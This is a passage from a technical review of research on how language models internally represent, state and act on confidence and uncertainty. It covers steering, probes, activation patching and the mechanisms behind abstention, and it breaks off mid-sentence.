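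In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of steering is better described as selective caution than as calibration. The best evidence for improved calibration is that average expressed uncertainty rose more for wrong answers (from 0.49 to 0.61) than for right ones (from 0.17 to 0.20). But Ji and colleagues did not test whether the wording was calibrated, which would mean, for example, that claims made with an expressed uncertainty of 0.3 were right 70% of the time. They tested whether the wording agreed better with semantic entropy, and the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.55. This increase is less impressive than it looks because the rule was designed to bring the two closer together. The rule also can't remove unnecessary doubt, and it provides no basis for adding doubt to a mistake that the model makes every time.

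Expressed uncertainty can also help predict errors. When the researchers added it to semantic entropy, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.76 on PopQA, but only from 0.792 to 0.797 on TriviaQA. They counted declined questions as free of error, and there were 31% of PopQA questions that Llama declined every time. Much of the PopQA gain may come from recognising these cases, which semantic entropy treats as certain.

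Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Ji and colleagues tried linear probes that predict both kinds of uncertainty from the question alone, an approach they adapted from *Semantic Entropy Probes*. With these predictions, Llama's confident errors fell only to 26.8%.

### Accuracy and stated confidence

Semantic entropy is only a stand-in for the chance of being wrong. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) measured accuracy directly by having models answer each question 50 times and recording the share of correct answers. They studied confidence stated as a number from 0 to 100, rather than doubt expressed in the wording. Their models were versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

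One prompt asked only for an answer, another asked only how likely the model was to answer correctly, and a third asked for both. Under the answer-only prompt, the predictions of a linear probe at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. The average projections for right and wrong answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91 if both classes are normally distributed.

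Miao and Ungar conclude that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong and fails to report it. Their probe does not establish this, because they do not compare it with a predictor that reads only the text. Earlier studies of correctness probes found that a problem's wording often reveals how hard it is, so the activations may represent the problem's difficulty rather than the model's own chance of solving it.

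A second probe predicted the number that the model stated under the confidence-only prompt. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04 at every layer. On its own, this is weak evidence that the two signals are separate. The covariance between the readings of two probes with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ is

$$\mathrm{cov}(w_1^\top x,\; w_2^\top x) = w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2,$$

which can be large even if $w_1^\top w_2 = 0$. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the two entries shared most of their noise, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular but their readings have a correlation of 0.8 within each class.

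Miao and Ungar therefore ran further tests with ten directions for each signal. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its explanatory power, and removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72–96%. The strongest correlation between a combination of accuracy directions and a combination of confidence directions reached 0.40 at one layer, so the two signals are mostly separate but still related.

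Differences in means gave a different result. Under the confidence-only prompt, the direction from low to high stated confidence had a cosine of +0.26 with the direction from low to high accuracy at layer 21. Under the joint prompt, the cosine reached −0.63 at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging the chance of success. But in their joint prompt, the rating comes before the solution, and they record activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The change must come from the prompt, perhaps because it includes the instruction to solve the problem.

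### Setting the stated number

To steer stated confidence, Miao and Ungar asked each question with 11 different notes attached, such as an instruction to assume that the model was probably wrong or to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the mean activation for low confidence ratings from the mean for high ones, then averaged these differences over questions to get a steering vector. This cancels the effect of the question but not of the note, since the high and low ratings of one question come from different notes. The vector may therefore partly represent an instruction to be confident.

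Steering changes the confidence a model states. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% after subtracting the vector and 86% after adding it. These were strong interventions, as the vector was three-quarters as long as an average activation. A vector computed from MATH also worked on three other question sets, and vectors from base models worked on the corresponding chat models. Steering had much less effect on Qwen on most question sets. Stated confidence also seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up, since Llama's unsteered average on TriviaQA was 48% in one experiment and 24% in another.

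The correction combines the accuracy probe with the confidence vector. The probe predicts the model's accuracy on a question, and a curve fitted on other questions gives the steering strength that should make the model state that accuracy as its confidence. The table shows the results on MATH, in percentage points. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy within groups of answers given with similar confidence. The last column gives the average gap for individual questions.

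| Model | Calibration error | Gap per question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 → 3.7 | 20.2 → 10.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 → 3.3 | 40.0 → 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 → 10.7 | 36.9 → 11.8 |

Both measures improved a great deal. The gap per question is the more demanding one, because a model could get a calibration error of zero by always stating its average accuracy. Miao and Ungar averaged 50 ratings for every question, so a single rating would be less accurate. The experiment shows that steering can set stated confidence quite precisely, but it doesn't make the model base its rating on the accuracy signal, because the researchers read that signal and choose the rating themselves. Showing the user the probe's prediction is a much simpler way to provide a calibrated number.

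### Ambiguous questions

A model can be unsure because it lacks a fact or because the question has more than one meaning. Nikas and colleagues studied the second case, using sentences such as "John and Anna are married", which could mean they are married to each other or to other people. The researchers computed separate directions for four kinds of ambiguity and tested them in seven models with up to 70 billion parameters.

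Steering had a selective but weak effect on whether the models judged a sentence to be ambiguous, and it could introduce errors. Asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, the model with an added ambiguity vector called the question slightly ambiguous and lowered its confidence from 5 to 4 out of 5. It justified this by inventing a 15th Dalai Lama, supposedly chosen in 2011.

The effect on calibration was unreliable. Nikas and colleagues compared the ambiguity vectors with 20 random directions in Llama-3.3-70B. The ambiguity vectors beat most of the random ones in some settings, but not consistently across question sets or ways of measuring confidence. When they measured confidence by the model's probability for its answer, steering worked best at 200% strength, where the added vector was twice as long as the activation. An improvement at that size is weak evidence of how the model normally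 handles ambiguity.

Fine-tuning worked far better than steering. The researchers' fine-tuning method, DART, trains a model on ordinary questions and penalises changes to its activations outside the space spanned by the four ambiguity directions. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B on AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions. In the table, calibration error runs from 0 to 1, and the F1 score measures word overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers.

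| Method | Calibration error | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for more than 90% of DART's reduction in calibration error. The ambiguity directions reduced the error further, which random directions did not, but the answers were slightly worse. These results are based on the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. When the models had to state their confidence as a number, calibration was much worse and the gains were generally smaller.

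### Four sources of doubt

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, divide uncertainty into four kinds: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. They build a direction for each from published lists of words, without any labelled answers. For a word $a$ and a chosen layer, they compute

$$g_a = \bar{J}^\top u_a,$$

where $u_a$ is the word's row in the unembedding matrix, adjusted for the final normalisation. The matrix $\bar{J}$ gives the average effect of a small change at the chosen layer on the activations at the last layer. Adding $g_a$ should therefore make the model more inclined to produce the word. The direction for ambiguity is the average for words such as "unclear" and "puzzling" minus the average for words such as "doubtless".

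To test whether models make these distinctions themselves, the researchers wrote 12 pairs of prompts for each kind of uncertainty, avoiding words that name it. In one pair, a morning van holds 40 crates and an evening van holds 64. The ambiguous version says that "it" was three-quarters full, while the clear version names the van. The researchers translated the difference in means into words. In Qwen3.5-27B, the ambiguity prompts gave "ambiguous", the conflicting-evidence prompts gave "controversial", and the missing-information prompts gave words for "cannot" and "unable to" in several languages.

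These three directions had cosine similarities between 0.51 and 0.65, so the sources overlap considerably. The four directions in U-Space are perpendicular only because the method makes them so. Its display of which kind of doubt each token expresses can also mislead, because the shares for the four kinds always add up to 100%, even at a token with no doubt to explain. For example, in an answer about Hamlet and Ophelia, the display assigns the final word, "her", to general uncertainty.

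To predict errors, Braun, Loose and colleagues multiply two quantities. One measures how well the activation at the end of the reasoning trace aligns with the four directions, and the other is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities during the trace. They tested this score on four sets of questions with Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Magistral Small. Wrong answers tend to follow longer traces, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.69. They therefore repeated the comparison among answers with traces of similar length, which reduced the AUROC for length to 0.52. In this comparison, their score averaged 0.69, while semantic entropy and next-token entropy each averaged 0.66. The improvement is modest, but their score uses only the original answer, while semantic entropy requires ten more answers and took at least 55 seconds per question in their test.

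They also steered Qwen3.5 along each direction. Adding the ambiguity direction partway through a reasoning trace made the model lose confidence in what it was working out. Adding the other directions while the model read the prompt made it hesitate even on simple questions. The evidence is individual answers at several steering strengths, so it is not yet known how often each direction produces its own kind of doubt.

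## Tracing where stated confidence is computed

Steering can change the confidence a model states, but it doesn't show how the model normally computes that confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigates two questions about this, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a chat model with 62 layers. The first is whether the model assesses its answer only when asked for a rating, or does so earlier and retrieves the result. The second is whether the rating reflects only the probability of the answer's tokens or other information as well.

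Neuroscientists have a similar debate about confidence in people and animals. On a first-order account, the same signal determines both a choice and the confidence in it. On a second-order account, confidence comes from a separate evaluation that only partly overlaps with the evidence behind the choice. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) explains that when a model always picks its most probable option, that option is also the one with the highest first-order confidence. A first-order signal therefore gives no basis for rejecting that answer, but a separate evaluation could.

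### The line break after the answer

Gemma answered TriviaQA questions. A new prompt then showed it each question and its own answer, followed by a line break, and asked it to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model computed its rating at the colon. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

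The line break comes before the request for a rating, so its activation can't reflect that request. If Gemma computes its confidence in the answer only when asked, the line break should not store a rating, and changing its activation should have little effect on the rating Gemma gives. If Gemma computes its confidence earlier and stores the result there, changing that activation should change the rating, and should do so in earlier layers than changes at the final colon. The researchers used the token just after the line break as a control.

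They first tested steering, using a difference-in-means vector computed from 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were right, so the vector can't simply represent correctness. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21–25. Steering worked best in layers 30–35 at the final colon and had no effect at the control token.

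This result is consistent with a stored assessment, but it is fairly weak evidence on its own. A model that assesses its answer only on request could also collect information about the answer from the line break, and steering there would distort that information. The stronger of the two main steering strengths was also less natural than the paper suggests. It left activations with a cosine similarity of about 0.993 to the originals, while 95% of natural pairs from different questions were above 0.998. But an equally large change at the control token had no effect, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the result.

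Activation patching restores one normal activation in a run that the experimenter has deliberately damaged. The researchers replaced the answer's token vectors at the input with averages from other questions, which reduced high ratings to the lowest class. They then restored the activation at one token and one layer, and measured how much of the lost confidence came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched rating} - \text{damaged rating}}{\text{normal rating} - \text{damaged rating}}.$$

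Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token recovered −1.4%. For an answer whose rating had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, a 24.3% recovery would raise it to about 0.24. The line break therefore contains information that can raise the rating, but restoring it at a single layer doesn't recover most of the loss. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly everything, as expected, because the model computes the rating from that activation.

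Noising replaces an activation with an average over many questions, to test whether the model's rating depends on it. Noising the line break disrupted some ratings, most strongly around layer 25. It should have had little effect if the model assessed its answer only on request. Noising the final colon disrupted ratings after layer 30, and noising the control token made no difference. The effects were again partial.

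Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line break represents confidence or only the content of the answer by swapping its activations between questions of similar length. Copying the line break's activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Both effects peaked at layer 26 and were larger than those of swaps between questions with similar ratings. The researchers conclude that the line break carries confidence itself, not just content that correlates with it. The swap can't quite establish that, because questions with high and low ratings probably also differ in how familiar their subjects are, and a swap would transfer familiarity too.

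### Blocking attention between tokens

Attention blocking sets the attention weight between two chosen tokens to zero, so no information can pass directly from one to the other. If Gemma computed its confidence in the answer at the final colon, blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer should disrupt the rating. If it instead retrieved an assessment stored at the line break, blocking attention from the colon to the line break should disrupt the rating.

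The original prompt has more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the line break and the final colon, and information could pass through these tokens. The researchers therefore also used a short prompt whose only instruction is to give a number from 0 to 9. The table shows the approximate shares of ratings that changed.

| Blocked connection | Prompt | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon reading the control token | Both | 10% |
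| Final colon reading the question and answer | Both | 10% |
| Final colon reading the line break | Long | No effect beyond control |
| Final colon reading the line break | Short | 21% |
| Line break reading the answer | Short | 20% |
| All later tokens reading the line break | Long | 20% |
| All later tokens reading the answer | Long | 70% |
| All later tokens except the line break reading the answer | Long | 40% |

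With the short prompt, blocking the line break from reading the answer had the largest effect in layers 22–28. Blocking the final colon from reading the line break had the largest effect in layers 30–36. Together with the earlier experiments, this suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break in roughly layers 21–28, then from the line break to the final colon starting around layer 30.

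These results are good evidence that the final colon does not assess the answer from scratch, but they don't show that all of the assessment happens before the request. With the long prompt, 40% of ratings still changed when the line break was the only later token that could read the answer, so other tokens must contribute, and nearly all of them come after the request begins. Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval "the dominant rather than the sole computational pathway". They also note that a block can miss information that moved between the tokens in earlier layers.

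In the main experiments, Gemma read an answer it had written earlier, placed in a new prompt that began with the rating instructions. These experiments therefore show an assessment that forms when Gemma reads its answer, before it reaches the request for a rating. The paper instead describes confidence as forming automatically while the model generates its answer.

The pattern was similar in Qwen 2.5 7B, with numerical ratings, and on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. It was less clear in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Patching and swapping at the line break changed its ratings, but noising there had no effect. Probes predicted the rating more accurately as the reasoning trace progressed, and most accurately at its last token. At the final colon, the model may therefore have retrieved the same information from the trace when noise disrupted the line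 break.

### More than token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether ratings merely reflect token probabilities by summarising the probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including their average and their lowest value. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. Adding the activation at the line break explained another 38% at layer 40, the best layer. The 38% may be an underestimate, since a separate regression with a different penalty explained about 75% of the variance from the line-break activation alone.

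Gemma computes the probabilities for the answer's first token at the colon just before the answer. Steering, patching and noising the activation there did not change the confidence rating, and a regression on this activation explained only about 20% of the variance in ratings.

This is strong evidence against the simplest first-order account, in which a rating is a readout of token probabilities. It is weaker evidence against first-order accounts in general, because six summaries may not capture everything that influenced the model's answer. For example, Gemma might have retrieved several candidate answers, which would affect both its choice and its rating.

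Even with the extra information, the ratings predicted whether an answer was right slightly less well than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. The 38% is variance in the model's stated confidence, and some of it may be unrelated to whether the answer is right.

Probes could decode both confidence and correctness from many tokens, including the control token and an earlier colon in the instructions, but steering at either of those two tokens had no effect. Probes alone would therefore have been misleading, since only the interventions showed where the model uses this information.

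### Correctness or commitment

If a model's confidence ratings contain more information than its token probabilities, the favourable interpretation is that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives a less favourable interpretation. It adapts an experiment in which a rat chooses a port according to a smell, then either waits for a possible reward or gives up. In the adapted version, a model answers a question and rates its confidence. Later, in a separate prompt, it decides whether to show its answer to a user or abstain.

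He compared how well the ratings predicted that decision with how well they predicted correctness. He called the difference in AUROC the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

He tested four models that answer without reasoning first (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The median gap was +0.13 for ratings on the ten-class scale and about +0.02 for the probability of the chosen option. In four reasoning models, the gap for ratings had a median of +0.16 and was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

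A gap like this can arise even if the rating is only an estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 0.5, its ratings would predict abstention perfectly, however badly they predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore used linear regression to remove from each measure the part that the other could predict, then tested what was left. The table shows medians for the four models without reasoning.

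| Measure | Gap before removal | Correctness (AUROC of remainder) | Abstention (AUROC of remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | +0.13 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Option probability | +0.02 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remainder of stated confidence still predicted abstention but no longer predicted correctness. Kumaran argues that if ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, this remainder would be noise and would predict neither. He concludes that ratings contain a separate component, a readiness to commit to the answer.

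That argument works only if the noise in the rating doesn't also affect the decision. Suppose a model overestimates its chance of being right on questions about famous people. It would rate those answers too highly and also show too many of them to the user. After the regression, the overestimate would remain in the rating and would still predict the decision, but not correctness. A consistent mistake in self-assessment would therefore produce the same result as a readiness to commit. Kumaran says that a poorly calibrated estimate can still count as confidence. Either way, a high rating is better evidence that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is right.

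His comparison with option probabilities is less reliable in reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than option probabilities did in four of the seven combinations that had both measures. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that which measure looks better can depend on how researchers compare them, even for the same answers.

Ratings can also be almost constant. More than 98% of Gemma 4's valid numerical ratings for one question set were 100, so Kumaran excluded that case from his main analysis. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence over 90% of the time when asked simply for a percentage.

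### Splitting two confidence directions

Kumaran next examined Gemma 4's activation at the token after the answer, before the model had seen the choice between committing and abstaining. A linear probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with 0.66. At the end of the question, before any answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about the decision therefore appears once the model has an answer. The ratings and option probabilities together predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the activation contains information about it that they don't fully capture.

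To test whether stated confidence has its own influence on the decision, he computed two difference-in-means vectors at this token. One, $w_V$, runs from answers with low stated confidence to answers with high stated confidence. The other, $w_P$, runs from low to high option probability. If $\hat{w}_V$ and $\hat{w}_P$ are the same vectors scaled to length 1, the shared part is their average, and the separate parts are what remains of each vector after removing its component along the other:

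$$w_{\text{shared}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{w}_V + \hat{w}_P), \qquad w_V^{\perp} = w_V - (w_V^\top \hat{w}_P)\,\hat{w}_P, \qquad w_P^{\perp} = w_P - (w_P^\top \hat{w}_V)\,\hat{w}_V.$$

For example, if $w_P$ = (1, 0) and $w_V$ = (0.4, 0.92), their cosine similarity is 0.4 and the separate part of $w_V$ is (0, 0.92), which is most of the vector. In Gemma 4, the cosine similarity was between 0.35 and 0.48 in the layers that best predicted abstention.

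On 200 new questions, Kumaran steered along each separate part at the last token of the prompt that asks for the decision. Steering towards low stated confidence increased abstention. Steering towards high stated confidence reduced it only slightly, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. Steering along the separate part for option probability also changed the abstention rate.

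The result shows that a direction derived from stated confidence can affect the decision even when it has no component along the option-probability vector. As with Miao and Ungar's probes, however, perpendicular directions don't make the two signals independent. The causal evidence also comes from one model. In Gemma 3, the two vectors had a cosine of about 0.80, and Kumaran judged that the separate parts would be too hard to interpret. He claims that the stated rating and the later decision draw on a common internal state, not that stating the rating causes the decision.

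### Confidence and backtracking

A reasoning model repeatedly makes a similar choice between keeping its current answer and reconsidering it. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three 32-billion-parameter models. About 87% of the reasoning traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average. After proposing an answer, they often wrote a word such as "Wait" or "But" and then checked their work again.

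After each proposal, the researchers inserted the phrase "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the model's rating. They computed a confidence direction from 100 proposals with high ratings and 100 with low ones. They added or subtracted this direction at the end of other proposals, without asking for a rating, and measured the probability that the next word would signal backtracking. In a later test, they added a small amount of the direction throughout the response.

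| Model | Backtracking probability, direction added | Backtracking probability, direction subtracted | Response length, steered throughout | Accuracy, steered throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −0.22 | +0.36 | −15.2% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.22 | +0.42 | −8.4% | −0.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −0.34 | +0.40 | −20.0% | −1.2 points |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the backtracking direction, which was computed by contrasting final proposals with earlier ones. But stated confidence differed by only 0.6 to 1.2 points between adding and subtracting the backtracking direction, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence direction. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in the layers where the confidence direction worked best. When the researchers translated them into words in Olmo, the confidence direction gave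 words such as "flawless" and "questionable", while the backtracking direction gave words such as "However" and "But". This suggests that the backtracking direction acts more directly on the choice of the next word.

Steering that began at a proposal partway through the trace had larger effects on length. Adding the confidence direction shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average, with about four fewer proposals. Subtracting it lengthened the rest by 2,511 tokens, with nearly five more proposals. Accuracy changed little, as one would expect if much of the checking only repeats an answer the model has already reached.

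Steering from the start of a response is riskier because some early backtracking corrects mistakes. Olmo's accuracy on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, although with only 30 problems this could be chance. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the lost accuracy on average, but shortened responses by only 3.0–10.4%.

It is less certain that the models normally use the direction to decide when to stop. Without steering, projections onto it had a rank correlation with stopping of 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen, but zero in the distilled DeepSeek model, where steering worked just as well. The projections correlated with the probability of a backtracking word in all three models. Cheng and colleagues also observed traces that ended in resignation, with the model settling on an answer because it had already spent so long on the problem, so high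 confidence isn't necessary for a model to stop.

### The value axis

Researchers can also find a similar direction without asking a model about its confidence. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction representing value, which in reinforcement learning means how likely the current course of action is to succeed. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt.

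They took the first paragraph written after the player discovered the rule, and subtracted the average activation before the rule was met from the average activation after it. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", for example, they subtracted the average for the text before the dash from the average for the text after it. This contrast also separates earlier text from later text, so position might explain some of the direction. The direction had an AUROC of over 0.95 on new rules, but that test used the same contrast, so the direction's effects on other tasks are more informative.

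In Qwen3-8B, projections onto the value axis predicted whether the model would mostly answer "yes" when asked if its solution to an AIME problem was correct, with an AUROC above 0.75. The projection fell sharply just before the model backtracked. Steering towards high value made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked if its solution was correct and less likely when asked if it was incorrect, so the direction doesn't simply favour the word "yes". This steering also reduced backtracking and led to shorter code with fewer comments in programming tasks. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects.

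Jiang and colleagues suggest that the confidence signals other researchers found could be part of this more general representation of value. Their evidence comes mainly from one 8-billion-parameter model, and they acknowledge that constructing the axis differently might give a different direction.

The value axis can also respond to things that have no bearing on success. The researchers trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", when choosing from a list. The preferred word had the highest projection of the options in 36.2% of trials after training, up from 21% before. The researchers then told these models to use the preferred word in function and variable names, which don't affect whether a program works. The models behaved more confidently, writing shorter code with fewer comments, as if steered towards high value. Other words had no such effect.

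## Declining to answer for lack of knowledge

A model can decline a request because the request is harmful or because the model doesn't know the answer. Declining for lack of knowledge is called abstention. Abstentions and refusals of harmful requests often open with the same apology, so the same mechanism may produce both. Two 2026 studies compared the directions for the two behaviours and both found some overlap, but they differ on how much. The causes of abstention help explain the overlap.

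### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to break the activation at the last token of each name into features, and scored each feature $j$ by how well it separated the two groups:

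$$s_j = \frac{\text{known names that activate } j}{\text{all known names}} - \frac{\text{unknown names that activate } j}{\text{all unknown names}}.$$

A feature that was active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. The known-name feature was chosen for having the highest minimum score across the four kinds of name, to avoid features that respond only to, say, famous athletes. The unknown-name feature was chosen in the same way, with the sign of the score reversed. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature responds to "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name feature responds to "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine".

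These features affect abstention. When the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name direction made it abstain almost every time, and ablating that direction greatly reduced abstention. Adding the known-name direction reduced abstention only slightly, but could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player. The ablation is better evidence than the additions, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the activations. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

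The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Chat training therefore seems to have linked an existing representation of familiarity to declining to answer, much as Arditi and colleagues proposed for harm and refusal.

The features also affect whether the model can retrieve a fact. Certain attention heads fetch facts from the last token of a name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even for known names. Some of the extra abstentions may therefore have come from a failure to retrieve the answer, not only from a signal that the name was unfamiliar.

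### Michael Jordan, Michael Batkin and Andrej Karpathy

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses familiarity. They built a more interpretable copy of the model out of features, mapped which features strengthen or weaken others, and tested the map by changing features in the original model.

In one example, the model was asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. It didn't recognise the name. Features that respond to almost any question in a chat activated a group of "can't answer" features, so the model was already inclined to decline before the name had any effect. The name then activated features for unfamiliar names, which strengthened that inclination. Features that respond to sports pushed the model to name a sport, but they were too weak to prevent the refusal. The model apologised and said it had no definitive record of him. Without the chat format, it continued the sentence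 "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

When the question was about Michael Jordan, the name activated features specific to him, which activated "known answer" features. These suppressed both the unfamiliar-name features and the can't-answer features, and the model output "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features for the Batkin question, the model output a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Weakening the same features for the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

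This mechanism can fail when a name is only partly familiar to the model. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated several known-answer features, less strongly than Jordan's but enough to suppress the model's tendency to decline. Those features reflected familiarity with Karpathy rather than the knowledge of his papers that the question required. Once the model had started to answer, a well-known paper from his field was a plausible guess. When the researchers weakened the known-answer features enough, the model declined instead.

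This account fits the examples well, but the evidence has gaps. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked were large compared with the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are successes.

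Training may not easily correct mistakes about half-familiar subjects. Cheang and colleagues used 1,000 examples of hallucinations whose activations resemble those of factual answers to train models to decline. On new hallucinations of this kind, the models declined only 33% of the time. The researchers think the models had no consistent pattern to learn because these activations depend heavily on the subject.

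### A model that answers by default

Some models do not decline by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei studied what separates abstention from confabulation (giving a fluent but wrong answer). He tested Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. Without the obscure facts, most wrong answers would concern recent events, and a probe could predict errors just by recognising recent dates.

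Each probe read the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The table shows how many percentage points the probes gained over the best of Kazei's predictors that used only prompt features, such as any year mentioned. The last column compares abstentions with wrong answers on Kazei's questions, and with all other replies on PopQA and TriviaQA.

| Model and questions | Predicting right answers | Predicting abstention |
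|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei's questions | +2.4 | +7.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Kazei's questions | A few points | +16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Kazei's questions | A few points | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | +24.9 | +18.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | +21.3 | +25.4 |

Qwen3-1.7B's activations clearly helped to predict when it would abstain, but they improved predictions of correctness by 3 points at most. On PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama's activations contained much more information about correctness than the question's text did, and most of the gain in prediction remained when Kazei excluded the questions Llama had declined. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suggests that the cause is a stage of Llama 3's training that taught it to decline questions it had confidently answered wrongly. That is plausible, but the model families differ in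 many other ways.

Qwen's abstentions had little to do with ignorance. All 147 were on questions about recent events. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions, although it got 102 of them wrong. Recency does not fully explain the abstentions, because the probe still beat the text predictors by 9.6 points among questions about recent events.

In Qwen, the signal that separates abstention from confabulation mostly reflects a choice of opening words. Qwen's abstentions nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". When Kazei mapped the probe's direction to tokens, the ten highest-scoring ones were all versions of "as". He then added the direction once, at the last token of the prompt, on questions that Qwen had answered wrongly. When the added vector was 0.9 times as long as the average activation, 97% of the replies opened like an abstention, but only 30% declined to answer.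 Forcing the opening words without adding the direction also led Qwen to abstain about a third of the time.

Steering the model the opposite way turned 77% of abstentions into wrong answers, while 93% of the correct answers stayed correct. Qwen had therefore mostly abstained on questions it could not answer correctly. The direction controls whether the model starts to decline, and what it writes next depends on whether it has learned the fact. These percentages come from groups of only 30 questions.

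Kazei found no sparse autoencoder feature that marks confabulation in Qwen. He concludes that this model attempts an answer by default and declines when something triggers a refusal, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default. Llama 3.2 3B behaves more like Claude, since it declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. The default probably depends on how developers train a model to chat.

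### Changing confidence to change abstention

Familiarity and confidence in a particular answer may both influence whether a model abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain. They gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, adjusted for calibration. They then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

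GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted these abstentions much better than the questions' difficulty, their subject or whether Wikipedia had relevant information did. But GPT-4o used its confidence inefficiently, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. On a different set of questions, the same confidence measure distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If confidence is normally distributed for both right and wrong answers, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would give an accuracy of about 94%.

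The causal test used Gemma 3 27B. The researchers ranked questions by the margin

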